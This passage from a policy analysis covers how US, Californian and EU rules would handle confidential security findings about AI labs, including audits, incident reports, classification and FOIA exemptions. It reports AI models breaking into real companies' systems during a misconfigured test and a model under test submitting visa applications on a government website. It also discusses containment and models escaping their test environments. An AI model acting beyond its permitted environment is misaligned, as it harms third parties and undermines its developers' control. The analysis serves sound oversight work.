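The auditor checks whether the lab complied with its own published framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. If the lab promised in its framework to replace factory passwords, Heron is a deviation. If that deviation is material, the auditor must describe it, give the lab's explanation and recommend improvements. If the lab promised only to follow good industry practice, the auditor has more room to leave Heron out. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a penetration test, so the auditor might not find the server at all. The under secretary could reduce this problem by setting demanding minimum requirements for frameworks.

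During the audit, the lab must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, but it may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. This keeps the most dangerous details off the audit firm's computers.

The lab then has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove text to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would surely remove Heron's name and location. It must say what kind of material it removed and why. The lab keeps the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

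The lab also sends the redacted report to the under secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. That report is already on the lab's website, so they learn nothing new from it. But a separate clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. The Commerce Department therefore learns about Heron, while the attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million for each day of a violation, apparently doesn't. The attorney general may request the report, but under the bill that copy is also redacted. The same clause lets the under secretary request a redacted report, which is odd because the under secretary should already have the full one. The drafters may have combined two approaches without reconciling them.

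Under the FRONTIER Act, the full audit, which names Heron, would have less specific protection at the Commerce Department than a brief incident report. The under secretary must restrict incident reports and risk summaries to staff with a need to know, but this requirement doesn't cover audits. The bill's FOIA exemption covers only what the under secretary receives under the rules on verification organisations, so the annual audit would depend on FOIA's ordinary exemptions. General federal rules on computer security and trade secrets would still apply, and the under secretary could add procedures by regulation. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to delete the audit.

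### The six-monthly assessments

For the very large developers, the verification organisation would report at least every six months. It would send its report to the lab and the under secretary at the same time, so the lab could not soften it first. The report would have to list every failure or material weakness the organisation identified, and recommend corrections.

The lab has 14 days to say what it will do, and the organisation then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By day 30 the lab must send the under secretary the main findings and the organisation's judgement. If new information overturns a conclusion, the organisation must file a further report within seven days. After two or three rounds, the under secretary would know which weaknesses had stayed open and for how long. A regulator needs this information to set deadlines and seek fines.

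This process would also create more copies, because the lab and the verification organisation must each keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. An organisation that assessed several labs would hold records of weaknesses at all of them, and might share parts of the work with subcontractors. The FRONTIER Act gives labs less control here than in the annual audit. They may impose only restrictions that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on all copying would make it hard for the organisation to keep the supporting material the law requires.

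Sharing assessments with state attorneys general creates a further risk. Under one clause, they receive redacted assessments. Under another, they can opt in to receive the assessment reports, with no mention of redaction. On the broader reading, dozens of state offices could each hold a full list of a lab's weaknesses. The FOIA exemption would not protect these copies, because FOIA covers only federal agencies and each state has its own public-records law. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that states which version the states receive.

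The July text is much stricter than SB 53 on incidents. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, whether or not it injures anyone. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and state attorneys general may also opt in to receive these reports.

Under the bill's emergency provisions, if the commerce secretary suspended a model for inadequate safeguards, four congressional committees would receive the order within three days. The order would have to describe the dangerous circumstances "with reasonable particularity". The secretary would have to keep as much of the submission unclassified as practicable but could put sensitive details in a classified annex. An order prompted by a security hole would need such an annex, since otherwise committee staff would learn where the hole was while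 the lab was still repairing it.

### The November revision and the rival bills

The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the text was meant to cover.

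Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on verification organisations.

Leaving state laws in place preserves stricter rules, but a lab might then have to report one theft to federal, California, New York and EU regulators, on four forms and to three different deadlines. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may instead accept compliance with a federal law whose reporting standards are at least as strict, even if that law doesn't require a report to California. In that case, the state would not receive its own copy, but attackers would have one fewer place to steal the report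 from.

Two other proposals would bring the government closer to the labs. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties among the act's features. Hashim and colleagues write that, under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Officials would then discover some weaknesses themselves, so the rules for their notes and laptops would matter as much as any rule about reports. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

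Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and like the FRONTIER Act it would use independent verification organisations. A company that needs approval has a strong reason to answer a regulator's security questions, but it also has a reason to play down its weaknesses, so an approval system depends heavily on how independent the verifiers are.

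Some outside reviews may take place before any of these bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The table compares the four sets of rules that spell out how information should move.

| Rules | Incident reports | Audit findings | What the public version may omit | How recipients must protect reports |
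|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (in force) | 15 days, to California's emergency office. Weight theft counts only if it causes death or injury | Not required | Trade secrets, security and safety details | Need-to-know access for internal-use reports; exempt from state records law |
| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | 72 hours, to an office in New York's financial regulator | Not required | Similar to California | Largely modelled on California |
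| **EU AI Act and code** (Act in force, code voluntary) | 5 days for a serious breach, including weight theft, to the AI Office | Outside security reviews, if confidentiality agreements allow | Details that would weaken security, and commercial secrets | Request only what is necessary, secure it, delete it when no longer needed |
| **FRONTIER Act** (July 2026 bill) | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department. Any unauthorised access to weights counts | Annual audit; assessments every six months for the largest labs | Similar to California, plus methods of preventing risks | Need-to-know access for incident reports; FOIA exemption for the six-monthly assessments |

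### Four labs and one faulty test

In May 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The four companies then made separate announcements over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

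Irregular confirmed only then that all four labs had disclosed the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with the firm, saying the test machines had live internet access although the instructions described the environment as a simulation. Constantin points out that four labs losing control of four models would suggest a problem with what models can do, whereas one misconfigured test suggests a problem with how labs manage suppliers. For weeks, the public had reason to believe that four labs had lost control of their models.

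SB 53 would probably not have required any of the four to report. Under the California law, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-ins seem to have fallen far below the threshold for catastrophic harm. The fourth category, deceiving the developer, doesn't apply because the models treated what they had been told about the test as true.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt, but doesn't define the phrase. Lawyers for the labs could argue that the models did what the exercise asked and that only the containment was missing. Constantin takes much the same view, calling it "a sandbox failure rather than an escape". If the reporting duty applied, the labs would have had to report by about the start of August, more than six weeks before Google's confirmation. That report would have gone to the under secretary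 in confidence, and the public might have learned of it only from an annual summary, the first of which is not due until January 2028.

The longest delay was the period of about two months between the tests and Irregular's warning, when the labs did not yet know about the incident. No reporting deadline would have shortened it, because each one starts when the developer learns of the incident. Under SB 53 and the July bill, a testing firm may report an incident as a member of the public but doesn't have to. This is a serious omission when several labs use the same supplier. A simple remedy would be to require outside testers to tell the affected labs and the regulator within a few days.

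Even four prompt reports might not have revealed the common cause. The July bill requires the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the name of any supplier. The under secretary could require the name by regulation. Only officials would see it, so it would help them connect the cases without revealing to attackers which testing firm to target.

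### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the European inquiries

A separate incident in July 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to seek new language on containment, meaning the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. The July text requires a developer to explain in its framework how it stops people from taking the weights, but the list of required topics doesn't mention stopping a model from escaping and entering someone else's computers.

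Neither SB 53 nor the July bill requires a lab to warn a company whose systems the lab's model has entered. Reports go to officials, who may take weeks to act on them, but the affected company has to change its passwords and look for damage. Other laws or contracts may require the lab to tell the company, but a duty in the AI law would be quicker to apply.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups want binding regulation and don't list the incidents they mean, but the staggered announcements about Irregular's tests support their complaint. Outsiders can't check whether the labs told California more than they told the public, because reports to the state are exempt from its records law. Confidentiality protects a lab's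 defences, but it also hides whether the lab reported at all. The office could publish the number of reports it receives each quarter without helping a thief.

In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

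The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. But the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a test on machines with a live internet connection looks like that in practice, even though its designers intended a simulation. If the exclusion does apply, the five-day deadline for reporting breaches may not cover a lab's unreleased models, which are often its most capable.

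A formal investigation would also make the confidentiality duties in Article 78 harder to meet. To judge whether the labs contained their models properly, the Commission would need to know how the labs monitor them and where that monitoring fails. Under Swire's model, defenders should guard these details most closely, and officials would have to keep them safe for as long as the case lasted.

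## Which confidential and classified channels can carry full findings?

The United States already has several channels through which a lab could send the government an unredacted finding, but Congress designed none of them for AI labs. Most of the voluntary channels protect companies partly by stopping regulators from acting on what they read. Classification protects a finding most strongly, but the engineers who have to fix the weakness may then not be allowed to read it.

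### Sharing by choice

The loosest arrangement is an agreement among the labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, announced one in 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Heron, the imaginary backup server with the factory password, would fit the first category. But the institute found it unclear exactly how members use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how a company must store another's finding or what happens if it leaks. Since the members compete, a lab would probably tell the others to check their backup servers for factory passwords without naming its own server. This would give the other labs most of what they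 need, but a regulator would need more.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the federal government. The term includes security vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, so many audit findings could qualify. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, from antitrust law and from public-records requests.

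The Act was meant to spread warnings quickly, so it is poorly suited to keeping findings secret. Indicators that companies submit through the Department of Homeland Security's system go automatically to seven departments and offices, including the Pentagon and the Treasury. The Act also bars federal, state and local authorities from using an indicator to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it. Officials could use the report about Heron to help write a general rule on factory passwords, but they couldn't fine the lab based on it.

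A lab also can't count on the Act lasting. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, then revived it for short periods. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the advocacy group filed in a lawsuit on 1 September, warned that the legal protections for a new government clearinghouse on software flaws would expire on 30 September. The Act was due to expire the same day, and it is unclear whether Congress has renewed it since. The government cited the Act on 30 October as a reason to withhold records about AI companies, but that doesn't show the Act was renewed, because the records date from before the deadline and the Act still protects information that companies shared while it was in force.

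A bill in Congress may adapt these protections to AI. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July. Its eight co-sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill cites the 2015 Act's definitions, FOIA, and a defence procurement law that lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "covered nations". The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law. Antitrust law gives competing labs good reason to want clear permission before they exchange security information.

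Voluntary sharing reaches only the companies that want to take part. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of improving security at AI labs. They judged that self-regulation and voluntary collaboration would achieve the least security but could still help in particular areas.

### Secrecy that limits the regulator

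The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002, offers tighter control. A company sends the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of vital infrastructure and asks the department to protect it. If the department agrees, only trained officials and contractors with a need to know may read it. They may analyse it and issue warnings based on it, as long as the warnings don't identify the company.

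In exchange for the information, the government agrees not to use a submission for other regulatory purposes without the company's consent, and nobody can use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit. A regulator that learned about Heron this way could not punish the lab for it. The regulator could still act if its own inspectors found the server, though the lab's lawyers might dispute whether the submission had prompted them to look.

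An AI lab might not qualify for the programme anyway. Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would badly damage the country, and a lab still has its weights after someone steals a copy. Some labs could argue that they qualify because hospitals or power companies depend on their models. But the programme protects information that companies volunteer, so it probably wouldn't cover a compulsory audit like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

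The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) makes reporting compulsory, but only after an attack. Companies in critical sectors will have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. Where possible, they must describe the weaknesses the attacker exploited and the defences in place. Such a report could reveal as much as an audit finding, particularly if the company hasn't yet fixed the weaknesses.

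CIRCIA requires the agency to protect reports to at least the federal "moderate" standard, which is meant for data whose exposure could do serious harm. A "high" standard covers data whose exposure could do severe or catastrophic harm. Moderate protection seems reasonable for most incident reports, but a description of a working route to a lab's model weights arguably belongs in the higher category. As with the 2015 Act, authorities generally can't base enforcement solely on a report, unless they have agreed to accept CIRCIA reports in place of the ones they require themselves.

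Companies don't have to report until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. It is unclear when the duty to report will begin or how many AI labs it will cover.

### The nuclear example

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep security findings secret and still act on them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it protects a category called Safeguards Information, which is sensitive but not classified and includes guards' plans and the layout of alarms. The commission's rules also protect the parts of audits and inspection reports that disclose uncorrected weaknesses, and it can use those parts to order repairs or fine the operator.

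After an operator fixes a weakness, the commission's rules allow officials to reconsider whether the details still need protection. Officials consider what the details would reveal about trends and other plants with similar systems. The same test would suit AI labs, since details of a repaired fault can still reveal a lab's habits.

A reader of Safeguards Information needs a work-related reason and a background check that includes fingerprints, but not a security clearance. That makes it much easier for a plant's own engineers to see what they have to repair. Readers must lock up paper copies and keep files on computers that unauthorised people can't reach over a network.

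AI regulators can't use the nuclear label because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear materials and plants. Congress would have to create an equivalent category and keep it in force. Homeland Security had a similar category for information about weaknesses at chemical plants, but Congress let the programme behind it lapse in July 2023. Mitch and colleagues drew on both the nuclear and chemical industries. Their strictest option would put an AI security institute inside the Commerce Department, with audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports and the government's own penetration tests. They rated this option highest for security but expected it to burden companies most.

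### When the government can classify a finding

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials can classify a lab's audit only if it meets three conditions. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into a listed category, such as weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An authorised official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The level is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

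An audit that a lab buys from a private firm doesn't meet the first of these conditions, but a finding about Heron could become classified in other ways. If National Security Agency hackers tested the lab and discovered the server, the government would have produced the finding itself. If an agency paid a contractor to run the test, the contractor would have produced it for the government. Officials might also add intelligence to the lab's finding, such as evidence that a foreign spy unit had already tried the password, and then classify the combined document.

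The situation is less clear when a lab simply hands over its audit. The government controls the copy it receives and could try to classify it, but this wouldn't normally stop the lab from using its own original. The lab should still agree on this with the government in writing first, especially if it works on classified contracts.

To read classified information, a person must have a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Background investigations can take months, and only US citizens qualify, with narrow exceptions. A company needs its own clearance to store classified material, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company. People may read the most sensitive intelligence only in a specially built room with alarms, soundproofing and a ban on phones.

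The penalties for leaking differ widely between channels. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a general law mentioned in the table, federal officials who reveal a company's secrets face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs.

| Channel | Who may read a finding | What they may do with it | Penalty for leaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Member companies | Presumably protect their own systems; the full terms are not public | Unknown, probably a contract claim |
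| **2015 Act** | Other companies and several federal agencies | Defend systems and inform general rules, but not regulate the company that shared it | Agency discipline; Trade Secrets Act for federal staff |
| **Protected Critical Infrastructure Information** | Trained officials and contractors with a need to know | Analyse it and warn others, but not regulate without consent | For federal staff, up to a year in prison and loss of the job |
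| **CIRCIA** | The cybersecurity agency and other agencies that receive the report | Respond and warn others, but generally not punish the company on the report alone | Trade Secrets Act for federal staff |
| **Safeguards Information** | People with a need to know and a background check | Repair the weakness, order repairs or fine the operator | Civil fines, and prosecution if the leak was wilful |
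| **Classified information** | People with a clearance and a need to know | Use it for official duties, in approved places | Up to ten years in prison, and more for spying |

### What classification costs

Suppose the National Security Agency finds Heron and classifies the result as Secret, and the engineer who runs the server is a Canadian without a clearance. Her manager can tell her to change the password but not why it is urgent, so she may put it off for work that looks more important. A structural weakness would be even harder to fix, because the people who redesign the lab's tools need to know what kind of attack they are defending against.

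Agencies can reduce this problem by writing an unclassified version, often called a tear line, for people without clearances. For Heron, "Replace the factory password today" would be enough. A tear line works well when the secret is how the government learned of the weakness, but it works badly when the weakness itself is secret, because engineers can't repair a fault they can't be told about.

Officials also classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon counterintelligence official, told a House hearing that as much as half of classified information might not need to be classified. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, or when they have significant doubt about the need. But they are rarely punished for classifying too much, while they can go to prison for leaking a secret. Classifying an audit unnecessarily would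 keep it from most congressional staff and make it hard for the regulator to cite in open court.

Foreign regulators can't read a classified finding unless the US agency that classified it agrees. The EU's code allows for such gaps in what labs hand over, and the European Commission might not know what was missing.

### The unpublished White House framework

Officials can also keep rules secret without classifying them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which labs would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners". The framework was supposed to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider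 threats and non-disclosure. Although the framework covers models rather than audits, it is probably the closest thing the US has to rules for how officials should guard a lab's secrets.

The administration didn't publish the framework, which it said it finished on time at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold for covering a model, but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but isn't a reason to keep the framework secret.

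Some of the framework's contents became public anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework limits which employees can access the models, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing such general rules would do little harm. Officials from several offices take part in the reviews, which may improve the judgement but gives a spy more people to target. Smaller companies generally haven't seen these safeguards, so they can't easily compare them with their own.

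In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House to release the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports their argument that secrecy would reduce public trust and entrench the most powerful labs, because open-source companies would not be informed. The organisations also wanted Congress involved.

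Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework and its legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government responded by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), these include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling labs which partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn up the list of partners from confidential customer lists, and that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that falls between the tests for Secret and Top Secret.

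The national-security exemption that the government used covers only classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, the document repeats the classified threshold, or someone classified the document later, which the 2009 order allows even after a records request, under stricter procedures. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusal. A lab worried about leaks might find the refusal reassuring, since it suggests that officials will fight to keep a company's information private. But outsiders can't check how well officials protect that information day to day.

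### Britain's access to new models

Close allies can lose access to new AI models even when nothing is classified. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a senior US official defended the request, saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

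Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a second reason, which is that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is the stronger argument, because a model that is good at hacking could expose systems that nobody has patched. Neither reason is a complaint about the British institute's security.

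On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the news. But a model is usually released to the public soon, so withholding it from an ally makes sense for only a few weeks. A finding about an unrepaired weakness may stay dangerous for years, and US officials would have a better reason to withhold it from foreign regulators for that long.

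### Who would receive the findings in Washington

No federal law yet designates an office to receive a lab's full security audit. The FRONTIER Act would create one in the Commerce Department. For now, the nearest candidate is the department's small Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). NIST describes CAISSI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It works through voluntary agreements, so a lab could decline to share an embarrassing audit.

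The centre's independence is in doubt. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office asked the labs to hold models back from Britain.

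By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. The centre would need money to build secure rooms and hire cleared staff before it could hold the most sensitive findings.

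Transformer's *Making CAISSI the AI agency we need* describes White House, Treasury and Commerce officials struggling for control of AI policy, and argues for establishing the centre in law. Congress could then define the centre's duties and decide who may read its files, though a statute wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

Some reports already go to the White House. On 9 October, its Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement, which set out no penalties or means of enforcement, followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Reporting that incident revealed little about Anthropic's defences. A lab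 handing over a full audit would have more to lose, so it would want to know which officials could read it and whether they could share it.

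## Can freedom-of-information requests force findings into the open?

The government could probably withhold findings about an AI lab's unrepaired security flaws from a FOIA request, but the legal reason would depend on who wrote the report and how the government got it. Old findings and officials' own notes are harder to protect. The closest precedent comes from the electricity industry. Requests for the names of companies that broke cybersecurity rules eventually led to the release of 141 names from past cases, but also led regulators to stop publishing anything about individual new cases.

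### How a request proceeds

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, American or not, can ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The request must describe the record well enough for staff to find it. The agency then has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, though many agencies have backlogs and take far longer. FOIA covers only records that the agency has made or obtained and that it controls, so a journalist can't use it to get an audit that never left the lab.

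If a company supplied the record in confidence, the agency normally warns the company and considers its objections before releasing anything. If the agency rejects those objections, the company can sue to stop the release. When only parts of a record are exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. In a penetration-test report, that might be the cover and a paragraph about the testers' qualifications.

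A requester whose request is refused can appeal to a more senior official in the same agency and then sue in a federal district court. The agency must justify what it withheld, usually in a list that describes each passage without revealing its contents. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the document in private.

Since 2016, an agency has been able to withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. *Inst. Energy Rsch. v. FERC* (2024), the Justice Department's summary of a ruling about officials' calendars, describes an explanation that satisfied a judge. The agency had identified "specific harms" and connected them to the information it was withholding.

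An agency could justify withholding the report on Heron, the imaginary backup server, by explaining that it names a machine that holds copies of the model weights and still accepts its factory password. Once the lab had changed the password and scrapped the server, the agency would have a much weaker case, because it would have to argue that the old fault still reveals something about the lab's habits.

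### Which exemptions could cover an audit

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In EPA v. Mink (1973), the Supreme Court held that this exemption didn't allow judges to inspect classified documents, and Congress changed the law the next year to let them. Judges still rarely overrule officials. In Military Audit Project v. Casey (1981), a federal appeals court accepted the government's reasons for withholding documents about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA had used to try to raise a Soviet submarine. But officials usually can't classify a test that a lab bought from a private firm, so agencies would need another exemption to withhold most audits.

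Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For thirty years, courts let them extend it to internal records that could help someone get around the law. The Defense Department used it 3,364 times in 2010, for just over a tenth of its exemption-based refusals, according to Unredacted's *The Supreme Court* (2011).

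In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act. Glen Milner had asked for data and maps showing how far the damage would spread if munitions exploded at a naval base in Washington State, and the Navy refused. The Court ruled 8–1 that Exemption 2 didn't cover them because it applies only to records about employee relations and human resources, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Other exemptions might still have allowed the Navy to withhold the maps, and the Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* advised agencies on alternatives. But agencies can no longer use Exemption 2 to withhold a lab's audit or a regulator's own notes on where a lab is weak.

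Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. In the leading case, CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments, because a statute required the agency's director to protect intelligence sources. Courts decide only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. They don't consider whether release would do harm, so this is the most dependable exemption where it applies. No federal statute yet specifically covers AI labs' audits, but a lab could gain this protection by sending a finding through a channel that has its own statute, such as the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme. Since 2009, Congress has required any new statute to cite Exemption 3 explicitly in order to qualify.

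For now, an AI lab that wanted to keep audit findings from being released would rely mostly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. Under a test dating from 1974, courts generally treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, won under that test after asking the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group, appealed, and in 2019 the Supreme Court discarded the test by six votes to three. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

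A lab would easily meet this standard for an unpublished penetration test, but not for anything it had put on its website. The exemption also doesn't cover what officials find themselves. If a Commerce Department employee tested the lab's network and discovered Heron, the lab couldn't easily claim to have supplied the information.

To withhold the findings, the agency might still have to show that releasing them would cause harm. In Seife v. FDA (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that, under Exemption 4, the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. A lab could point out that a thief with its weights could sell the same service for less. The danger to everyone else is a better reason for secrecy, but it wouldn't count under that ruling.

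Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, including civil enforcement by regulators, if release could cause one of six listed harms. The most relevant are interference with a case and danger to someone's life or physical safety. In a 2014 case brought by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the federal appeals court in Washington let the agency that manages dams on the Mexican border withhold maps of the areas that would flood if the dams failed. The court often defers to agencies' predictions. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* describes a 2025 opinion in which the court deferred to the FBI.

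The law-enforcement exemption has obvious gaps for AI labs. An agency can withhold a finding because releasing it would interfere with a case, but only until the case is over. To show a danger to life, the agency would have to argue that a thief could use the finding to steal a model, and that someone could then use the model to make a weapon. A judge might find that danger too remote. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would also struggle to show that it had compiled the report for law enforcement, because it works by voluntary agreement.

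Banks get the broadest protection, because Exemption 8 covers anything related to the examination reports that financial regulators use. In Consumers Union v. Heimann (1978), a consumer group sought the parts of those reports that dealt with banks' compliance with lending-disclosure rules. The appeals court refused, even though these parts had little to do with whether a bank might fail. Bank regulators may also examine companies that provide services to banks, so their report on an AI lab in that role might qualify for the exemption.

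### One report in three offices

Suppose a lab voluntarily gives CAISSI a penetration-test report that describes Heron, its office and its factory password, and a journalist requests the report. The Commerce Department would ask the lab for its objections and then withhold nearly everything under Exemption 4. The journalist might do better to request CAISSI's emails about the report. Officials could remove passages that repeat the lab's findings and withhold frank internal advice under a separate exemption. They would have more trouble justifying withholding the date the report arrived and how long they took to answer it.

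If the FRONTIER Act became law in its July form, the result would depend on how the same report reached Commerce. If it came with one of the six-monthly assessments, the bill's FOIA exemption would cover it and Commerce wouldn't have to show any harm. If it came as an appendix to the annual audit, Commerce would need one of the ordinary exemptions. Exemption 4 would probably still apply, because since Argus Leader a company can keep information confidential even when the law requires the company to submit it. The journalist could already read the redacted audit on the lab's website, so only the redacted passages would be in dispute.

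The federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the state's Public Records Act does. SB 53 exempts from disclosure the reports it requires labs to submit, which don't include penetration test reports. If a lab attached a penetration test report to a required incident report, the office could reasonably treat it as part of the incident report and therefore exempt too.

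If the lab had sent the report separately, it is less certain whether the office could withhold it. California's exemption for records that reveal weaknesses in computer systems covers only public agencies' systems. Another exemption covers critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give the office, but a lab might not count as critical infrastructure. The office could also argue that the report contains trade secrets. If that failed, it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A judge would almost certainly let the office withhold Heron's name while the password still worked, but might order it to release the date of the test and the number of findings still open. The journalist could go straight to state court, because the act provides no internal appeal.

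### The electricity penalty notices

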